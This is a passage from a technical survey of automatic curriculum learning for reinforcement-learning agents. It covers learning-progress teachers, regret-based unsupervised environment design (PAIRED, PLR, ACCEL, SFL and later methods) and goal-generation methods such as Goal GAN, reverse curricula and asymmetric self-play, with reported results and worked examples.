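If three clusters had average progress of 60, 30 and 10, they would receive 48%, 24% and 8% of the tracks, and the remaining 20% would be random. The teacher can detect slow changes because step 2 uses a long history, and it favors recent changes because step 3 uses a short window.

Portelas and colleagues compared ALP-GMM with random tracks and with a hand-made curriculum called Oracle. Oracle draws tracks from a small window of settings, starting at the easiest corner of the range. Whenever the student's average return over 50 tracks exceeds 230, the window moves a step towards harder tracks. They chose the window's size and direction, and the return threshold, based on several earlier runs.

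Each student was tested on 50 settings spread over the whole range, and a setting counted as mastered if the return exceeded 230. With the standard two-legged walker, ALP-GMM's students mastered 39.6% of the settings on average after 20 million steps, against 18.2% with random tracks. Oracle led for the first 10 million steps, but its students then got worse and finished significantly behind. With a short-legged walker, for which most tracks were impossible, Oracle did best, with more than 20% of settings mastered, against 14.9% for ALP-GMM. With a four-legged walker, training on random tracks was enough to master nearly every setting, and Oracle did worse than any other method.

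In a harder environment with 12 settings, two of which changed only the colour of the obstacles, ALP-GMM reached 80% after 80 million steps and Oracle 68%. Oracle was again well ahead early on, because it had been given information about where the easy tracks were.

Oracle lost its lead because its students forgot the easier tracks. In a typical run, its window reached the hardest corner after 10,500 episodes and stayed there, on tracks the student could not master. Oracle had no equivalent of ALP-GMM's 20% random tracks, and a version that kept revisiting easy tracks might have held its early advantage. The comparison therefore shows only that this particular hand-made curriculum performed poorly by the end of training.

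ALP-GMM was also fairly robust to impossible tasks. Raising the maximum stump height from 3 to 5 lowered its average with the standard walker from 39.6% to 34.3%. The average for RIAC, an older progress-based method that divides the range into boxes, fell from 32.1% to 20.5%.

A student's return can change without the student learning anything new. In *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning*, Scheler, Niehues and Klink (2023) point out that a student may score higher on an unfamiliar track by reusing an old skill. ALP-GMM would count that as progress and send the student to similar tracks. The researchers gave less weight to changes at low returns, arguing that improvements at high returns more often reflect new learning. On the stump tracks, their version reached about the same final performance as ALP-GMM, but sooner. However, they ran it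 only three times, and the result depended on a new setting they had to tune.

### Collecting 107 items in Minecraft

Minecraft is a good test of curricula because its items depend on one another. A player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone for a better pickaxe, which can mine iron. In each trial, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave an agent five minutes of game time to obtain a requested item, chosen from a set of 107. They counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time.

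Their teacher keeps a running average of the success rate on each item, p_fast, and a running average of that average, p_slow, which lags behind. Learning progress is the difference between the two. Before subtracting, the teacher transforms both values to give more weight to items with low success rates:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

With this formula, an improvement from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. In the five-task example, B's progress becomes 0.12 and D's 0.04, so the teacher still returns to D but favours B more strongly. It then makes about 90% of its draws from roughly the top fifth of items by progress.

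The researchers also added an exploration bonus that rewarded the agent for picking up any of the items, regardless of which one was currently requested. In the "dynamic" version, the bonus for an item ended once the agent's success rate on it passed 10%.

| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Random requests | 17 |
| Random requests, fixed bonus | 43 |
| Random requests, dynamic bonus | about 70 |
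| Requests by improvement only, dynamic bonus | 79 |
| Requests by absolute progress, dynamic bonus | 82 |

The exploration bonus added about 53 items, most of the gain, and choosing requests by absolute progress added another 12. The researchers did not report a run with the progress curriculum and no bonus, so the curriculum's effect on its own is unknown. They plotted only one run per method because each run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, but they report that results varied little between runs.

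The totals of 79 and 82 are close, but the teacher that counted only improvements was unstable. For example, when the agent got better at collecting saplings, this teacher selected saplings more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items, so the teacher selected those more often too. Meanwhile, the agent forgot how to obtain underground items, and the number of learned items dropped sharply before recovering over the next 1,000 to 2,000 updates. The teacher that used absolute progress prevented these cycles by selecting underground items again when their success rates fell.

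### Predicting progress on goals the agent has barely tried

Keeping a separate record for each task becomes impractical when the agent has tens of thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a language-model agent on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal. Measuring every goal just once with 20 rollouts each would have used as many episodes as the training itself.

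Earlier methods reduced the work of measuring progress by having an expert sort the goals into groups and measuring progress for each group. MAGELLAN instead learns which goals are related. A language model processes each goal, and a small network on top of it predicts the agent's chance of success. Both train on the outcomes of recent episodes. The system also stores older copies of the predictor and estimates learning progress as the absolute difference between the current prediction and an old one. Since the model represents similar goals in similar ways, one success at growing a plant can raise the predictions for other plants that the agent has not tried to grow. Freezing the language model and training only the small network gave poor results.

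They tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water and feeds animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, and 80% of the goals were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water. Growing carnivores was the hardest category and made up only 0.1% of the goals, or about 25.

Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in all four categories of possible goals. A teacher with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the expert had put all the impossible goals in a separate group, which made them easy to avoid. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which start every new goal at zero. MAGELLAN's error was largest for carnivores,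 at 0.30.

The researchers also replaced all the goals with new ones at several points in training. When the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar and continued with them, doing about as well as the teacher with expert groups. When the agent had stopped making progress on every goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the teacher with expert groups found learnable goals sooner.

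### Progress on one task and progress overall

Even a perfect estimate of progress can lead to the wrong choice. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, list three conditions that together make it optimal to train on the task with the most expected progress:

- All tasks matter equally.
- Training on one task does not immediately change performance on the others.
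- Training on one task does not affect how much the agent can learn later.

A useful curriculum usually includes tasks that help the agent learn other tasks. In Minecraft, learning to make a wooden pickaxe is valuable mainly because it makes stone and iron reachable. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) extends the expected-improvement argument to related tasks. It shows that, for an agent with one target task, the best practice task is approximately the one whose policy update moves the policy furthest in the direction that would improve performance on the target.

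Pappalardo and colleagues tested how much these conditions matter on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. When all goals counted equally, choosing goals by absolute progress worked better than choosing them at random or from a band of intermediate success rates. It did much worse when only one difficult goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, the average success rate was 2% for reaching the dungeon and zero for collecting 64 pieces of wood and for placing a furnace. Because only the target counted, this teacher gave no weight to progress on the other 255 goals and sampled them evenly until the agent began to improve at the target.

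Before training, the researchers then asked a language model which goals would help the agent learn others and which skills would show that it was ready for a goal. This let the teacher value progress on smaller amounts of wood before the agent had collected 64. Success rates rose to 44% for the dungeon, 17% for wood and 79% for the furnace, although the five runs on each target varied widely. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers shuffled the goals in the language model's map of which goals help which. But in the successful dungeon and furnace runs, the shuffled map still happened to favour a real prerequisite, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe before placing a furnace.

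## Scoring environments by regret

Unlike learnability and learning progress, regret can in principle separate an impossible task from one that the agent has not learned yet, because it compares the agent with the best that any policy could do on the same level:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

### A game between a generator and an agent

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem of choosing levels by algorithm "unsupervised environment design". A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as wall positions in a maze, and a generator fills them in to suit the agent's current policy. This makes training a two-player game. The agent is always trained to maximise its return, so the curriculum depends on what the generator is trained to maximise.

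Suppose that a maze pays up to 1 for reaching the exit, and less for a slow route. The generator can choose among four mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (a wall seals off the exit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the edge of competence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Solvable, but the agent always fails | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Domain randomisation picks each of the four mazes with equal probability. A minimax adversary tries to make the agent's return as low as possible. At first, the sealed maze and the last maze serve this goal equally well, since both return 0. But the agent may eventually learn to solve the last maze, while the sealed one will always return 0, so the adversary ends up sealing exits. A generator that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing either the sealed maze or the mastered one.

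Scoring by regret ranks a solvable maze that the agent always fails above one that it sometimes solves, although the agent may learn nothing from constant failure. High regret shows that the agent could do better on a level, but not that it is ready to learn how.

### What the guarantee covers

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

π* = argmin over π of [ max over levels θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

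Suppose the generator maximises regret and the agent minimises it. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent's policy has this property.

Dennis and colleagues compare minimax regret with alternatives on small examples. Suppose policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximising the worst return picks A. But A's regret on the first level is 100, and B's regret never exceeds 1, so minimax regret picks B. Maximising the average return can go wrong too. A policy that earns 100 on four levels but fails the fifth and earns 0 there averages 80, which beats a policy that succeeds on all five and earns 75 on each.

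Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax-regret policy solves every solvable level if some single policy can do so and the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the variation among successes or among failures. For example, if failure earns 0 and success earns between 0.6 and 1, a policy that always succeeds has a regret of at most 0.4, while failing one solvable level gives a regret of at least 0.6. If a slow success earned only 0.2, the proof would no longer hold, because a policy that always succeeded slowly could have a regret of 0.8.

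The theorem applies only if the game reaches equilibrium. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, acknowledge that nothing ensures it will, and in practice researchers stop training after a fixed number of steps. The theorem is a reason to choose regret as the objective, but it guarantees nothing about any particular trained agent.

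### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows for a freshly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), repeats four steps:

1. The generator builds a maze by placing the agent, then the exit, then one block of wall at a time.
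2. The protagonist, which is the agent that the developer wants to train, attempts the maze several times. So does a second agent, the antagonist.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three learn from the result.

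The generator gets no reward for sealing the exit, since both agents then score 0. The reward also favors fairly easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist fails both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short maze and 0.6 in the long one. The generator then gets more reward for the short maze. Dennis and colleagues argue that this pushes the generator toward the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot solve, and that it has to move on to harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

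The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. A solvable maze that neither agent can solve scores 0, which keeps mazes that are too hard out of training but also means that the score is no longer true regret. The equilibrium result for PAIRED therefore also requires that the generator and antagonist have together found their best possible response to the protagonist. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

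The researchers tested the trained agents, without further training, on human-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a minimax adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. On a harder maze called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. In a second experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the researchers removed the limit on the adversary's strength, the minimax adversary held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

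### Replaying and mutating levels

PAIRED's generator places dozens of blocks before it receives a single reward, so the reward gives little information about which blocks mattered. Trained generators also tend to produce mazes that are too similar. Later methods mostly generate levels at random and focus on selecting among them.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced the best known of these methods, Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), in 2021. PLR keeps a buffer of levels with high estimated regret and alternates at random between generating new levels and replaying stored ones. When it generates levels, it runs the agent on them and stores those that score highest. When it replays levels, it favours those with high scores and those the agent has not visited for a while, and updates their scores after the agent has practised on them. The original version trains the agent on both new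 and replayed levels, whereas Robust PLR trains it only on replayed levels and runs it on new ones only to score them for the buffer.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues published in 2022, adds mutation. It takes levels that the agent has just replayed, makes small random edits such as moving an object or adding a wall, and stores the edited versions that have high estimated regret. This lets it search near a useful level instead of relying on random generation to produce a similar one.

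As in the corridor, selection matters most when few random levels are useful. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) paired random grid worlds with random instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Most pairs were impossible, for instance because the instruction mentioned a door and the level had none. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost no test problems, while those trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL did far better. A version of ACCEL that started with one room, one object and a one-step instruction, and added complexity only through mutation, also performed well.

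### Two estimates of regret

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist. They estimate regret from the agent's own episodes and its critic's predictions of the return. The two usual formulas are positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ)

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

Here T is the length of the episode, V(oₜ) is the critic's prediction at step t, and rₖ is the reward at step k. The term δₖ measures how much better or worse the outcome at step k was than the critic had predicted. The discount γ gives less weight to later rewards, and λ controls how much later steps count in the sum. PVL is the average amount by which outcomes exceeded the critic's predictions, with shortfalls counted as zero. MaxMC is the average gap between the agent's highest return so far on the level and the critic's prediction.

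The formulas are easier to compare in a simplified case where the only reward comes at the end of the episode, γ and λ are both 1, and the critic makes the same prediction at every step. Suppose the agent solves the maze at the edge of its competence one time in three and gets a reward of 0.9 each time it does.

| Maze | True regret | Critic's prediction | Average PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
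| At the edge of competence | 0.6 | 0.3 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mastered | 0 | 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 0 | 0.7 (too low) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Solvable, but the agent always fails | 0.8 | 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 |

With an accurate critic, both scores are useful. MaxMC equals the true regret once the agent has found the best solution. PVL equals the reward for success times p(1 − p), so in this simple case it is learnability scaled by that reward. But if the critic underestimates the value of a mastered maze by 0.3, that maze gets a higher PVL than the one at the edge of the agent's competence. A solvable maze that the agent has never solved scores zero on both, although its regret is the highest in the table.

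### Estimates that follow success

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked how the two estimates behave in a real training run. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot steers round obstacles to a goal using only distance readings from a laser scanner, its own speed and the direction of the goal. They took the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. They selected 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate so that mastered levels would not dominate. Then they ran the agent again on every selected level and compared both estimates with its success rate there.

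MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many solved levels scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the critic, which predicts returns poorly when the robot can see little of its surroundings.

They also looked at the levels that each method had stored during training:

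| Levels | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Random levels with the highest p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

By this measure, the curated buffers were hardly better than random levels, and the agents spent most of their time on levels they could already solve. The last two rows come from a different agent, so the comparison is approximate. When four robots had to navigate at once, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation.

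The levels in the last row come from the method that Rutherford and colleagues propose instead, Sampling For Learnability (SFL). In JaxNav it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Compute the success rate p on each level and keep the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train the agent on levels drawn from these 100 for 50 updates, then start again with new random levels.

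In the Minigrid mazes, a standard test for these methods, half of the training levels in step 3 are random.

Scoring takes 10 million simulator steps per round at these settings, and the training that follows takes about 6.6 million. Still, an SFL run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for Robust PLR, because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the scoring steps need no gradient computation. With a slow simulator, the extra steps would make training take much longer. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL slightly fewer updates in the one-robot comparison, to match ACCEL's computing time. With four robots, they matched the number of updates instead, and on one machine SFL took 25 hours while ACCEL took 18.

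### Testing on each agent's worst levels

Researchers had usually tested such agents on a handful of hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary and doesn't test robustness, which is the main selling point of regret. Their alternative measures the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst few percent of cases:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
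2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Pick out the levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%, or 100 levels.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success.

The second run removes the bias caused by bad luck in the first. An agent that solves a level 80% of the time will occasionally succeed in only five of ten attempts, and researchers who used the first run's results would mistake this for weakness. Each agent is tested on its own worst levels, so two agents may be judged on entirely different levels.

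With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had about the same success rate over all 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels across a wide range of cut-offs for "worst". With four robots, SFL beat the regret-based methods. In the Minigrid mazes, most methods performed about the same on the hand-designed test, and SFL again did better on the worst cases. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and the goal change from task to task.

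These results do not count against regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues included a method that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from solvable levels, which is close to exact regret when every success yields about the same reward. It matched SFL on the hand-designed test and the worst levels. Without the filter for solvable levels it did badly, because 1 − p gives impossible levels the top score. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL improved both methods, which also suggests that the weakness is in the regret estimates.

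A large part of SFL's gain comes from leaving out levels that the agent always solves or never solves. A version that gave the same score to all levels with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 still beat every regret-based method in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than SFL did. Another version excluded never-solved levels and used a score that fell steadily as p rose. It did as well as p(1 − p) in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid.

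SFL assumes deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, but they did not test this. SFL also needs random generation to produce enough valid levels, which becomes unlikely in a very large space of environments.

### Regret that training cannot remove

Better estimates would expose another weakness of regret, which is that training cannot always reduce it. Beukman and colleagues describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do across both mazes is to turn at random, for an average return of 0. A policy that knew the layout would earn 1, so the regret on each maze stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

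If the environments also include ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, a generator that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, because regret in the ordinary mazes can never exceed 0.9. The agent therefore never learns to solve the ordinary mazes. Its policy still counts as minimax regret, because its largest regret is 1 however it performs in them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

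Choosing levels by regret can keep an agent from learning levels it could solve. One experiment showed this with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In some levels it can see which lever is correct, and in others the answer is hidden and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives an average return of about −9.7 against a possible 10, a regret of about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is never more than 2. Robust PLR, given the exact regret, trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed to pull the correct lever even when it could see the answer.

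The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, runs the regret game in rounds. After the first round, it excludes levels that the agent cannot tell apart from those already chosen and repeats the game on the rest. Later rounds change the policy only in situations that could not have arisen on the earlier levels. This preserves the original guarantee, while regret elsewhere can only fall or stay the same. ReMiDi's agent found every visible lever. In a walking task for a simulated ant, where some levels required a hidden arbitrary action, ReMiDi scored 257 on undisturbed walking, compared with −50 for Robust PLR. The method requires determining whether a given sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is often impractical to compute.

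Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain irreducible regret. They say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level. Imprecise regret estimates also happen to help prevent stagnation, because they do not reliably identify the highest-regret levels.

Scoring by learnability only partly protects against this problem. A hidden lever that the agent guesses correctly once in 64 tries scores just 0.015, so SFL would rarely select it. But an agent that turns at random solves each T-maze half the time, so both mazes get the maximum score, as the coin toss does. SFL's stated assumption that levels are deterministic does not exclude the T-mazes, because each one is deterministic. SFL also needs the agent to be able to see what distinguishes one level from another.

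### Newer estimates

Later researchers have mostly tried to fix the regret estimates, though PVL remains in use. For example, Liu and Chen (2026) use it in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* to decide where to concentrate training on a map of levels ordered by difficulty.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that PVL captures only the critic's errors, and that an agent may also do badly because it cannot foresee the effects of its actions. Their method, built on ACCEL, trains a network to predict what happens after each action and adds the network's average error to PVL. A second term, co-learnability, raises a level's priority if estimated regret on the next batch fell after the agent trained on that level. This is a crude measure of transfer, because every level in a training batch gets the same credit.

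On 12 unfamiliar mazes, TRACED's agents had an average success rate of 66% after 10,000 updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for Robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and Robust PLR 65%. Cho and colleagues report no 20,000-update result for TRACED, because longer trial runs of both TRACED and ACCEL oscillated after converging. The results are therefore evidence that TRACED learns faster, but not that it produces a better final agent. Over three runs in JaxNav with four robots, TRACED did about as well as SFL.

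It is also unclear which of the two additions contributes more. In one set of runs, success fell from 70% to 40% without the prediction error and to 65% without co-learnability. In another, success was 60% with the prediction error's weight set to zero and 50% with co-learnability's weight set to zero, which reverses the order. Random events would keep the prediction error high, as in the design that Schmidhuber replaced in 1991.

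Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, criticise PVL because the agent usually does worse on a hard level than the critic predicted, and PVL counts that as zero. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), measures how much value the agent lost after reaching a good position. Suppose the critic values the start of a maze at 0.5, a junction further on at 0.7, and the dead end where the agent finishes at 0.1. If the critic is right and the maze is deterministic, a better policy could have got at least 0.7, so the agent lost at least 0.6. MNA averages such gaps over different starting points and lengths of the episode.

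A critic that overestimates returns could make it look as if the agent had missed rewards in an impossible maze, so MNA gives a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. Like MaxMC, it therefore fails to identify levels that are solvable but still too hard for the agent.

Mead and colleagues also returned to trained generators. Their system, DEGen, builds each maze while the agent explores it, filling in only the parts that come into view. The generator can then receive a reward for each part instead of one reward for the whole maze. This method requires knowing how a level's layout maps to what the agent observes, which is simple in a grid and much harder in a three-dimensional game or on a physical robot.

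Mead and colleagues tested DEGen on mazes that contain a key and a locked door. The agent can ignore both in most random mazes, because the door blocks the only route to the exit in just a few. PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, and SFL did poorly too. They suggest that an episode's final outcome, which is all that learnability uses, may be too little information here. PLR with MNA was the best of the replay methods, and DEGen with MNA did better still. Its lead grew when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, sizes at which useful random mazes are rarer. However, they compared the methods after equal numbers of agent updates, and training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. They consider the replay methods the better choice for ordinary small mazes, where PLR and ACCEL with MNA finish at about the same level as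 DEGen.

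## Generating goals just beyond what the agent can do

A score such as learnability can rank goals, but the teacher first needs goals to rank. Drawing them at random works only if a fair share are reachable. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a simulated point that could move only within a thin slab of a larger space. In two dimensions the slab filled 20% of the space, but in six it filled well under 0.1%, so nearly every random goal was unreachable.

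Researchers have tried four other sources of goals: a trained generator, the area around a known target, a second agent, and the edge of what the agent has already reached.

### Training a generator

Florensa and colleagues' method, Goal GAN, adapts the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. The examples here are goals that the agent sometimes reaches. One round goes as follows:

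1. The generator G proposes 200 goals, and the algorithm adds 100 earlier ones so that the agent does not forget them.
2. The agent trains on these goals for five policy updates.
3. The algorithm labels each goal y = 1 if the agent's success rate on it was between 0.1 and 0.9, and y = 0 otherwise.
4. The discriminator D and the generator then train on the labelled goals:

D minimises E[ y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

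G minimises E[ D(G(z))² ]

Here g is a labelled goal and z is the generator's random input. The discriminator learns to output 1 for labelled goals of intermediate difficulty, and −1 for all other labelled goals and for generated goals. The generator is trained to move the discriminator's output for generated goals to 0. The researchers added the term with (1 − y), which lets the network learn from goals it should avoid as well as from goals it should imitate.

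The labels show only roughly whether a goal falls within the band, because the agent attempts most goals no more than four times per round. In effect, a goal gets the label 1 if the agent both succeeded and failed at least once. With four attempts, this happens 88% of the time for a goal with a true success rate of 50%, and 19% of the time for a goal with a true rate of 5%.

The generator also needs initial training, because an untrained agent would fail nearly all of an untrained generator's goals, and nearly every label would be 0. Florensa and colleagues therefore first run the untrained policy and train the generator to produce goals resembling the places the policy visits.

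In a maze with several branching paths, the agent's average success rate over all reachable positions rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze also learned faster with Goal GAN than with random goals. Only about 20% of Goal GAN's goals were of intermediate difficulty at any time, but the robot learned almost as fast as with an idealised teacher that drew goals at random and kept only those of intermediate difficulty. That teacher needed orders of magnitude more attempts. An imprecise generator was good enough in this case, though the goals had only two dimensions.

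Goal GAN was built for an environment that stays the same. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) points out that if the layout changes with every episode, a stored goal may be impossible or meaningless in the next one. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, addressed this with a generator that can observe the current environment. Their "setter" S receives random numbers z and a requested success rate f, and outputs a goal for the agent, or "solver". A third network, the judge J, predicts the solver's chance of success. The setter minimises the sum of three terms:

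- Validity, E[ −log p(S⁻¹(g, f)) ], where g is a goal that the solver has achieved, deliberately or by accident. S⁻¹ runs the setter backwards to find the random input that would have produced g, and p is the probability of that input. This term makes the setter more likely to propose goals like those achieved.
- Feasibility, E[ (J(S(z, f)) − log(f/(1 − f)))² ], which penalises a gap between the judge's prediction and the request, both in log-odds. If the request is 50% and the judge predicts 90%, the penalty is (2.2 − 0)², or about 4.8.
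- Coverage, E[ log p(S(z, f)) ], which is high when the setter keeps proposing similar goals.

The requested rate f varies evenly between 0 and 1, so the solver gets a mixture of easy and hard goals.

Racanière and colleagues tested this in a simulated room of coloured objects, where the goal was to bring a given colour, or two adjacent colours, to the centre of the agent's view. If the room contained no green, the agent might have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them. Removing any of the three terms made the solver substantially worse at pairs of colours, though some combinations of fewer terms were enough for single colours. A setter trained on coverage alone proposed very varied goals, but most were impossible.

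Generators typically fail by collapsing to a few kinds of goal. The agent's success rate on those goals can still look healthy, so the trainer should also test the agent on a fixed sample from the whole goal space. When Racanière and colleagues rebuilt Goal GAN with the same type of network as their own setter, it collapsed, and they had to return to a simpler network. That version matched their method at finding locations, but on the colour tasks it drifted toward goals that were too easy. They had modified the algorithm to train the generator and the agent simultaneously, so this did not test the original code. In a grid world where objects combine into new ones, their own setter could not reliably generate feasible goals once they added more objects and colours.

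### Working backwards from a known target

When the agent has a single target, the teacher can keep the goal fixed and generate starting states, as in the corridor with twenty choices. Narvekar and colleagues trace this idea to "learning from easy missions", a method by Asada and colleagues that moved a robot's start progressively further from the goal. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated it:

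1. Put the agent in a state where the task is already complete, such as a key turned in its lock.
2. Take random actions for 50 steps at a time and record the states along the way, until there are 10,000.
3. Pick 200 of these as new starting states and add 100 old ones.
4. Train the policy from these starts.
5. Keep the starts from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and repeat from step 2 with those in place of the completed state.

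The algorithm has to generate the random movement through actions, because adding noise directly to a robot arm's joint angles would often place part of the arm inside another object.

Florensa and colleagues tested a simulated arm with seven joints on two tasks. One was to slide a tight-fitting ring down a peg. The other was to insert a key, turn it clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. With starts drawn uniformly from a region within 40 cm of the target, ordinary training reached success rates of about 10% on the ring and 2% on the key. In the test data, the ring was already on the peg in 14% of the starts and the key was inside the keyhole in 22%, so ordinary training failed even from many of the starts that look easiest. The reverse curriculum taught the arm to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. Expanding from every start, instead of only those of intermediate difficulty,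 also worked but was slower.

The method works only if the trainer knows one state in which the task is complete and can place the agent in any state, and if random actions can undo the task. A robot could not learn to crack an egg this way, because no sequence of actions leads from a cracked egg back to a whole one. In such tasks, the generated starts stop spreading and the success rate from the real starting state stays at zero, even though the agent does well on its training starts.

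The expansion can also be uneven. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that a biased set of starts can slow the expansion or make the policy overfit. To counter this, they train several agents in parallel and periodically swap the agents' critics.

### Letting a second agent propose

Nobody has to specify a target state if another agent can demonstrate one. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob takes over from that state and has to restore the original one. Their rewards are:

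R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling factor. An episode has at most t_max steps, and if Bob fails, t_B is set to t_max − t_A.

One of the test environments was a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, where t_max was 80 and γ was 0.1. Suppose that Alice walks to the switch, turns on the light and stops after 10 steps. The maze resets, and Bob takes 14 steps to do the same. Bob's reward is −1.4 and Alice's is 0.1 × (14 − 10) = 0.4. Other outcomes would give:

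| Outcome | t_A | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is faster than Alice | 10 | 8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Bob is a little slower | 10 | 14 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Bob fails a short task | 10 | 70 | 6 | −7 |
| Bob fails a longer task | 30 | 50 | 2 | −5 |
| Bob fails a task half as long as the episode | 40 | 40 | 0 | −4 |

Alice earns most from the shortest task that Bob cannot do, and nothing from a task that takes half the episode or more.

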